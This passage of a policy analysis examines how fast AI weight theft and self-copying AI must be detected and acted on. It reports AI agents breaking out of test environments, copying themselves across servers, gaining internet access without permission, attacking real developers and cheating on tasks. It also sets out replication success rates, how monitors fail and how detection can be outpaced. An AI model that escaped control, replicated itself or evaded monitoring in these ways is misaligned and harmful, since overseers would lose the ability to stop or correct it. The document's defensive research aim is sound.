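Kutscher also mentions that many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If an intruder is discovered after 400 days, the logs from the first 310 are gone, and no one can find out what was stolen in that time. A register of weights would therefore have to keep its entries for years.

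In a smaller incident in 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, but the access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped the company off in April. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes, so nearly all of the delay was in detection.

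### What AI companies say about their security

RAND, an American research institute, rates the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at SL4 can resist most standard operations by leading intelligence services. SL5 is meant to withstand the operations those services care about most. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The companies don't publish their levels, and the guess is now a year and a half old.

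Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level itself regardless of what competitors do. It plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for signs of theft or sabotage.

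As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's public roadmap set targets of January 2027 for the central records and July 2027 for a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. The company had also built a prototype that checks whether replies to real customers come from the right weights. As part of that work, it began signing all token traffic inside its systems so that it can detect tampering. The signatures have so far exposed one rare, harmless fault. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

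These dates are for building defences. The public roadmap, which Anthropic has partly redacted, contains no target for how quickly the company would notice a theft and no figure for how large a leak the prototype could miss. Anthropic says it can't assure any specific level of protection against future attackers. The timing is also tight, because Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the July target. Anthropic (2026) separately proposes that the law treat any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

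A model could also steal its own weights. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 argues that the company would probably catch a model that tried to copy itself out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), isn't convinced. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company didn't notice until a later review, which it started because of events at OpenAI. It might well also fail to notice a model sending out its weights over such a connection.

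Thiergart's task force wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by about 2028, but lists as an open question whether a company could serve customers from such a system. If it couldn't, the strongest models would be safest if used only inside the company, where far less text has to leave the building and a strict output limit causes little trouble.

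## How soon must a self-copying AI be noticed?

A model that has stolen its own weights still needs a computer to run on, and it has to keep running when people try to switch it off. The deadline for noticing it depends mostly on how quickly one copy can become more copies than anyone could remove.

METR named this threat "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. This description covers both a model that has escaped from its developer and a public model that somebody set loose on purpose.

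### Who could see each stage

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists four things an AI must be able to do to replicate: obtain the weights, obtain money or computers, run a copy, and keep the copy running. The number of copies grows if each copy then does the same.

| Stage | Who is best placed to notice | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | The developer | An unapproved load of the model, or a large outgoing transfer |
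| Getting money and computers | Payment firms and cloud companies, or the owner of a hijacked server | A customer who fails an identity check, or a break-in |
| Running a copy | The cloud company or hosting provider | A very large new file and unexpectedly busy chips |
| Persisting after discovery | Whoever tried to remove the copy | The same activity coming back |
| Growing | Nobody alone | Similar reports from several companies |

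These signs are ambiguous. Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models between servers, so a hosting provider can't treat every such transfer as suspicious.

The first row also doesn't apply if the weights are public, because no developer would see anyone taking them. In a few of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website without being told to, instead of copying them from the machine it was running on.

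By contrast, an AI could stay inside its developer's buildings and run extra copies on the company's own chips, where only the developer could notice them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an AI might do this simply because companies train models to solve problems by almost any means, and more computing power helps. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

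Identity checks are probably the most useful barrier against an AI that has to rent its computers. Banks already check who their customers are, and cloud companies could do the same before renting out many chips. One RepliBench task required models to fool a simple check of this kind, and in 2025 every model failed. AISI concluded that an AI without human helpers would have serious trouble using ordinary financial services. But it expected scores to improve substantially with better image generation, so those failures are weak evidence about today's models. Identity checks also don't stop an AI that breaks into servers instead of renting them.

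### What models have done in tests

RepliBench contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks. AISI ran seven leading models on it, allowing ten attempts at each task, and the best model had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 evaluations. This doesn't require much reliability, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model reached the same mark in nine evaluations.

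According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computers, but weaker at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

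RepliBench tests each ability separately. A model that completed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research therefore tested a longer sequence of steps. They told an agent to break into a second server, copy a model's weights and software to it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

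| Model | Success when it attempted the task | Success if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open weights | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Their results show that they can break in and install a model, but not that either could escape from its developer.

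The open models copied themselves. In one trial, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness, no defences, suitable chips, and login details stored where a successful intruder would find them. The agent also knew the target's address, whereas outside the test it would have to search for one. On the other hand, Air and colleagues didn't tune the software around the models, and many failures came from slow transfers or agents running out of working memory. The closed models they tested are also now most of a year old.

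Smaller machines may soon be enough for an AI to copy itself. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested at Anthropic whether models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. In simplified tests, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect these small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

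Some broader reviews are more sceptical, but they rest on older evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) calls the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It considers two studies from 2025, RepliBench and one in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts after the researchers had given it access to the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that loss of control would require a combination of abilities that AI systems lacked at the time. Three months later, Air and colleagues had combined several of these abilities in a laboratory.

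The biggest gap in the evidence is still how long copies can persist. Nobody tried to remove the copies in the Palisade tests, and a copy that survives for an hour on an undefended server may not survive a competent administrator's attempts to remove it.

It is also unclear how often a model would try to copy itself without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services.

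Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate, but the 2026 version dropped that requirement. OpenAI moved replication into a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Outsiders therefore can't assume a developer will hold back a model that can replicate.

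### How growth sets the deadline

If the number of copies doubles every d days, then

days to grow from N copies to M copies = d × log₂(M ÷ N)

Going from 10 copies to 10,000 takes about ten doublings, which is 20 days if the number of copies doubles every two days and 300 days if it doubles every 30. The table also shows what happens if nobody notices for 14 days, the median time before detection in the company break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

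| Doubling time | From 10 copies to 10,000 | Copies after 14 days, starting from 10 | Share that defenders must remove each day to stop the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | As many as there are usable machines | Nearly all |
| 2 days | 20 days | 1,280 | 29% |
| 7 days | 70 days | 40 | 9% |
| 30 days | 300 days | 14 | 2% |

These doubling times are illustrations, because no one has measured the growth of a self-copying AI in the wild. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in days, which is closest to the second row. The one-hour row is an extreme based on the Palisade tests, where each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, transferring the larger Qwen model (about 119 GB) would account for only about 16 minutes of that. The one-hour row also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that another easy server is always available. If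 only 33% of attempts succeeded, the doubling time would be about two and a half hours.

In practice the AI would run out of machines. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into. This limit matters only when the population gets close to it. If there were room for 20,000 copies, and growth slowed in proportion to the room left, reaching 10,000 would take 11 doubling times instead of ten. If there were room for only 5,000, the population would never reach 10,000. Defenders might therefore learn more from a survey of vulnerable machines than from a precise estimate of the doubling time. Household devices would raise the limit greatly, though copies on them would be slow and not very capable.

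An AI that pays for its computers faces a different limit. The larger Qwen model runs on two H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so 10,000 copies would cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million a day. The copies could multiply only as fast as they earned money:

doubling time = cost of starting another copy ÷ daily profit per copy

Suppose each copy of a small model needs a server that costs $36 a day, and the cloud company wants a week's rent, $252, in advance. A copy that earns $40 a day makes a daily profit of $4, so it needs 63 days to save the advance rent for a second copy, while one that earns $72 a day needs seven. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls AI systems that cover their own costs a near-term possibility, and notes that people already experiment with agents for trading and freelance work. But experimenting with trading is far from earning a steady profit, and payment firms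 could see the transfers.

To turn growth into a deadline, someone has to choose how many copies are too many to shut down. Taking 10,000 purely as an example, and allowing ten days to confirm the alarm and respond,

largest number at which noticing still helps = 10,000 ÷ 2^(10/d)

With a ten-day response, defenders could wait until there were about 7,900 copies when the number doubles every 30 days, 3,700 when it doubles every seven days, and 310 when it doubles every two days. If it doubled twice a day, even noticing the first copy would be too late for a response that slow, and only an automatic shutdown could work.

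### How long it took to notice agents in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 show how long it took to detect AI agents taking unauthorised actions. Neither involved runaway copying, but the people in charge faced a similar problem.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs in which agents from seven models attacked simulated computer networks. AISI had left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

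This began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran could have caught the behaviour sooner, and it is now building such monitoring.

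Three days would be soon enough for most of the growth rates in the table. A population doubling every two days would not quite triple in that time. But stopping the runs didn't remove the accounts and messages that one agent had left on the software platform GitHub. Later agents had found and used them, so AISI had to work with GitHub to clear them away. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also went back through around 40,000 old transcripts to find out whether it had missed earlier cases.

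OpenAI took longer, 11 days, to detect its agents' unauthorised internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its internal tests regained that access on 8 July. By 11 July they were running their own commands on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alert exposed the agents on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. An AI whose copies doubled every two days would multiply 45-fold in 11 days.

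An internal team at OpenAI had seen a warning much earlier, in late May, when it observed agents using the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was. A deadline for detection should therefore count as met only when the people who can act understand what is happening, not when an employee first sees something strange.

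Both organisations employ security specialists and owned the machines on which the agents started. The owner of a hijacked TV box has neither advantage.

### Would a few hidden copies be enough?

Computer worms have been copying themselves between machines since the 1980s, and defenders have plenty of practice removing them. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) reports on a cheap experimental AI worm and notes that not all experts see a reason to panic.

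An AI is also hard to hide on a server, because its file takes up many gigabytes and running it keeps expensive chips busy. The owner of chips worth several dollars an hour has a reason to check who is using them. As with hidden chip sites, more copies mean more chances of exposure. If each copy had a 1% chance of being noticed each day, a population that started from one copy and doubled every two days would have a 90% chance of being exposed by day 13, when it had about 80 copies. That would be two weeks before it reached 10,000. With a 30-day doubling time, the chance of exposure would reach 90% by about day 80, when only six copies were running and the population was still more than ten months from 10,000.

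Exposing one copy doesn't reveal where the others are, though. If defenders removed 99% of a population of 10,000, the remaining 100 could grow back to 10,000 in 13 days if they doubled every two days, or in six and a half months if they doubled every 30 days. Removing 99% would be thorough enough for ordinary spam, but at the faster rate defenders might have to do it again every fortnight. Air and colleagues stress that there is no single off switch, so even if somebody had the authority to order a shutdown, defenders would have to disable every copy.

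Fixing a security flaw may not stop the AI from spreading either. An ordinary worm usually depends on a few known flaws, and it stops spreading once enough people have installed the patch. In the Palisade trial across three continents, Qwen found and used a different flaw at each step. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator to figure out unfamiliar devices on its own, which ordinary malicious software can't do.

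The optimistic view seems right for now for data-centre servers, because suitable machines are scarce, someone is paying for them, and a cloud company can switch off thousands at once. The view is weaker for household devices, because owners rarely check what their devices are doing. Even a slow replicator could outlast several clean-ups there.

The growth formula gives no deadline for copies that stop multiplying. If ten copies each had the same 1% daily chance of exposure, it would take 23 days to reach a 90% chance that someone had noticed at least one. Ten copies of a weak model could do little in that time, but ten copies of a model that can break into well-defended networks could do serious damage without multiplying further. The deadline would then depend on how long the attack took.

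Defenders should get some warning before a more capable self-copying AI becomes available to everyone. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a test showed that a closed model could survive a determined effort to remove it, cloud companies might have about half a year to prepare before anyone could download a model that could do the same.

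## Is there time to confirm an alarm and act on it?

AISI could stop its cyber tests within an hour of the alert in July 2026 because its own staff controlled the machines. Confirming an alarm and acting on it take longer when the suspect controls them. Someone first has to pick the alarm out from the day's others and look for more evidence. Inspectors then ask for access, a board or regulator decides whether there was a breach, and a government chooses a response and enforces it. In the deadline inequality, all these steps count as time to confirm and respond. Nuclear inspectors have gone through most of them at least twice, and the dates are on record.

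### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's analysis of samples pointed to plutonium that the country had not declared. Separating plutonium produces waste, so inspectors wanted to examine two sites that looked like waste stores. The table shows how the dispute developed, based on IAEA and United Nations records.

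| Date | Step | Days since the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 1992 | IAEA officials visit one site but take no samples from its lower level | 0 |
| 30 November 1992 | The agency raises the mismatch with a North Korean minister and asks to return | 77 |
| 9 February 1993 | The agency's head formally demands a special inspection | 148 |
| 25 February 1993 | The agency's board backs the demand and sets a deadline | 164 |
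| 12 March 1993 | North Korea gives notice that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 179 |
| 1 April 1993 | The board finds North Korea in breach and reports it to the Security Council | 199 |
| 11 May 1993 | The Security Council votes | 239 |

About half of the 239 days passed between the request to return and the finding of a breach. The IAEA first asked for a visit under an earlier invitation from the minister instead of using its right to a special inspection. By then somebody had covered and landscaped one of the two sites. North Korea said the buildings were military, and in April the IAEA was still offering arrangements to protect any military secrets.

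According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the Security Council called on North Korea in May to reconsider leaving the treaty but imposed no penalty. The group says North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Letters held by the United Nations show that the two sides were still arguing about access in September.

By February 1994, North Korea and the inspectors were arguing about what an inspection could cover. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea said inspectors could check only whether anyone had diverted material since February 1993, when regular inspections stopped. Such a check would have restored continuity of knowledge but left the original mismatch unexplained. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants in October 1994, 25 months after the first visit.

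Inspectors can move faster if governments agree on access in advance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under its newer agreements, the Additional Protocols, because doing so is much easier politically. The paper recommends starting an AI verification system early, even with gaps, so that inspectors already have the legal powers and precedents they need when governments want to close those gaps.

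### Iran, 2002 to 2006

Iran's case took longer still. American television stations showed satellite pictures of nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak on 12 and 13 December 2002, according to DW's *Chronology of the Iran Nuclear Standoff* (2006), and Iran agreed to an inspection. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, 33 months after the broadcasts. The board reported the matter to the Security Council another 133 days later, on 4 February 2006, according to Security Council Report's *UN IAEA Documents*.

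The Council then gave Iran until 28 April to suspend enrichment, according to DW. On 11 April Iran announced that it had enriched its first uranium. SBS's *Key developments in the standoff over Iran's nuclear programme* dates the first sanctions to 23 December 2006, four years after the pictures appeared. The UK government noted in 2008 that Iran had still not stopped enriching, despite four Security Council resolutions.

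Much of this time was spent on negotiation rather than on establishing the facts. Iran suspended uranium conversion from November 2004 to August 2005, which allowed more time for talks. Iranian and Russian officials were still claiming progress on a compromise in February 2006, the month of the referral, according to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

These histories therefore show how governments behave when they think they have years. Governments might act faster if they knew that a forbidden training run would finish in 29 days, but they would have to act much faster. In the North Korean case, the board took 16 days just to back a formal demand for access, and 100,000 B200s can finish a 10^26 run in 13 days.

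### Ten false alarms a day

Both disputes began with evidence that deserved serious investigation, but automated monitoring of AI would raise many false alarms. If a monitor makes 10,000 checks on honest work a day and 0.1% of them raise an alarm, investigators receive 10 false alarms a day.

Suppose a real breach happens once every 100 days, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it. Over 100 days, investigators would receive about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, even though each check correctly clears honest work 99.9% of the time.

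The time lost depends on how many alarms the investigators can settle. If a team settles eight a day while 10 arrive, the backlog grows by two a day. After 30 days it holds 60 alarms, and a new one waits more than a week for its turn. A team that can just about keep up has trouble too, because alarms arrive in bunches and some cases take longer than others. For a single queue with random arrivals and random case lengths, the standard formula is

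average days from alarm to verdict = 1 ÷ (alarms the team can settle per day − alarms arriving per day)

| Alarms the team can settle per day | Average time to a verdict, with 10 arriving |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 hours |
| 12 | 12 hours |
| 11 | 1 day |
| 10.5 | 2 days |
| 10 or fewer | Keeps growing |

A team with twice the capacity it needs on an average day reaches verdicts ten times as fast as one with 10% to spare. Its investigators would be idle half the time, but paying for that spare capacity may be the cheapest way to shorten the response. Investigators could also take the most alarming cases first, though a clever cheat would try to avoid looking alarming.

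A second, independent check helps even more. If it confirms 1% of false alarms and 90% of real ones, false alarms fall from 10 a day to one every 10 days, and about one confirmed alarm in 13 is real. But the two checks together catch 81% of breaches instead of 90%, and the second can take days if it means rerunning a piece of training.

The two checks also have to fail for different reasons, or the second will simply confirm the first one's mistakes.

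### When the legal clocks start

Some laws and codes already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. These deadlines start once a company knows about an incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to detect one.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report | Does it cover weight theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 5 days | Yes, including theft by the model itself |
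| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Only if it results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Only if it results in death or injury |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, defines exfiltration broadly to include unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer. The deadline drops to two days if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

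The American state laws are much narrower. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer whose model weights were copied by a thief might not have to report it for months, until someone used the copy to hurt a person. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same limit. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, so developers would have to report some escapes before anyone was hurt. Both require a developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

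OpenAI's incident of July 2026 shows how the periods add up. Its agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the company connected its own alert to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the clock started on 20 July, a five-day period would end on 25 July, 17 days after the breach began. New York's 72 hours would end on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August, if those laws applied. Mandiant found that spies go unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and after a delay that long, the difference between 72 hours and 15 days hardly matters.

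A company also has some control over when it "knows" about an incident. One team at OpenAI had seen agents using the internet without permission in May, but nobody understood what it meant. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start once the company has the facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reaching that conclusion. The EU code similarly covers incidents that a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood". The Commission adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

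Nothing in New York's reporting section says how quickly officials must review a report once they have it. Under the EU code, a developer with an unresolved incident has to send an update at least every four weeks, which is nearly the whole length of a 29-day training run. And none of the three lists of incidents includes a training run that breaks a compute limit. (Developers must notify the Commission separately about models that reach the AI Act's threshold.)

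### A line between Washington and Beijing

If a stolen or self-copying model turns up in another country, that country's government needs to be told. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Within a week both governments announced they would set up a channel for this. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI".

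The announcements leave out most of what would determine the channel's speed. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes the channel as still a concept. It says the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China had not publicly put anyone in charge of its end. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

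Even a well-staffed communication channel can only pass on incidents that the sender already knows about. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to create their channel after American models carried out cyberattacks in the United States and Mexico, and that the developers were slow to discover those attacks.

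The line would probably help most with a self-copying AI, because neither government wants one on its servers. If the warning included the addresses of the infected machines, the other government could start disconnecting them the same day. Without the addresses, officials would have to find the machines themselves, and they might wonder whether the warning was a trick. A government running a forbidden training run would be very unlikely to report it. The September talks left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the line isn't a way to resolve disputes about smuggled hardware.

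*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls would also show how long an alert takes to reach someone who can act on it, which nobody can currently estimate.

### Who can order a stop

Detecting a breach is of little use if officials can't stop it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall suits a product that turns out to be dangerous, because it removes the model from the market. But it doesn't affect a stolen copy, and it comes too late to stop a forbidden training run from finishing.

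New York's law relies on fines. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a large developer's failure to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one. Renting 100,000 H100s for a 29-day run costs more than $200 million at about $3 an hour per chip, so a $1 million fine would add less than half a percent. The law also forbids large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but that statement covers things like ownership and contact details, not individual training runs.

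If a regulator has to win a hearing before it can stop a training run, a 13-day run will usually finish first. An alternative is to let an official order a short pause immediately and require a higher body to confirm it later. MIRI's draft treaty already takes this approach to its compute limits, which the head of the technical body can lower immediately, subject to the council's approval within 30 days. If stop orders worked the same way, training would be paused while the developer waited for a hearing.

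### Acting before anyone is sure

Some breaches are too quick for even one official. A thief with a 1 gigabit per second connection needs nine minutes to copy a 70 GB model, so equipment has to respond on its own, and nearly all its responses will be to false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. An automatic response is worth its cost if

harm prevented by each correct response > cost of one mistaken response × false alarms per real alarm

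Cutting off an entire data centre of 100,000 chips for an hour, at $3 an hour per chip, wastes at least $300,000, and customers lose more. With the earlier figures, there are about 1,100 false alarms for each real one, so an automatic cut would have to prevent about $330 million of harm per real alarm to be worthwhile. The data centre would also be offline for 10 hours a day, which no owner would accept.

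Equipment could cut off a single rack instead. If the rack holds 72 chips, wrongly cutting it off for an hour costs $216, so doing so makes sense if the harm prevented exceeds about $240,000. Or the equipment could wait for the second check, which leaves about 12 false alarms for each real one. Cutting off the whole site would then make sense if the harm prevented exceeded roughly $3.7 million. A frontier model is surely worth more than that to a thief, so waiting for the second check is worthwhile if it finishes before the model has been copied.

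The equipment can also slow the connection down. Suppose an alarm goes off five minutes into the theft, when the thief has 37.5 GB. At full speed, the rest would take just over four minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take seven hours, long enough for someone to wake up, log in and check the alarm. If the alarm is false, customers will have had slow service that night. Slowing the connection works best against thefts that need a fast one.

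The natural automatic response to a suspicious training run is to pause it. The run can restart from its last saved copy, and it gets no closer to the limit while investigators work. Like Iran's suspension of uranium conversion, a pause allows more time for the rest of the response. But 10 two-hour pauses a day would leave the developer four hours for training. Monitors would have to reserve pauses for alarms that had passed a second check, and a treaty would need to cap how long each pause could last. Otherwise each government would suspect the other of raising alarms to slow it down.

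A cloud company that disconnects a server because it might be running a self-copying AI could harm an innocent customer, such as a hospital that has just installed a large model of its own. Cutting the server's network connection but keeping its memory does less damage than wiping it, and preserves evidence about where other copies went. Waiting is also risky, because if the copies double every two days, they will multiply elevenfold during a week spent checking with the customer.

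Anyone who learns what triggers an automatic response can set it off on purpose. A rival might try to knock a data centre offline by sending it traffic that looks like stolen weights. Keeping the response small and brief limits what an attacker gains.

None of this justifies automatic responses that nobody can undo. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the case. Boarding the ship could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, a far greater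 harm than the hour of work someone would lose to a mistaken network cut.
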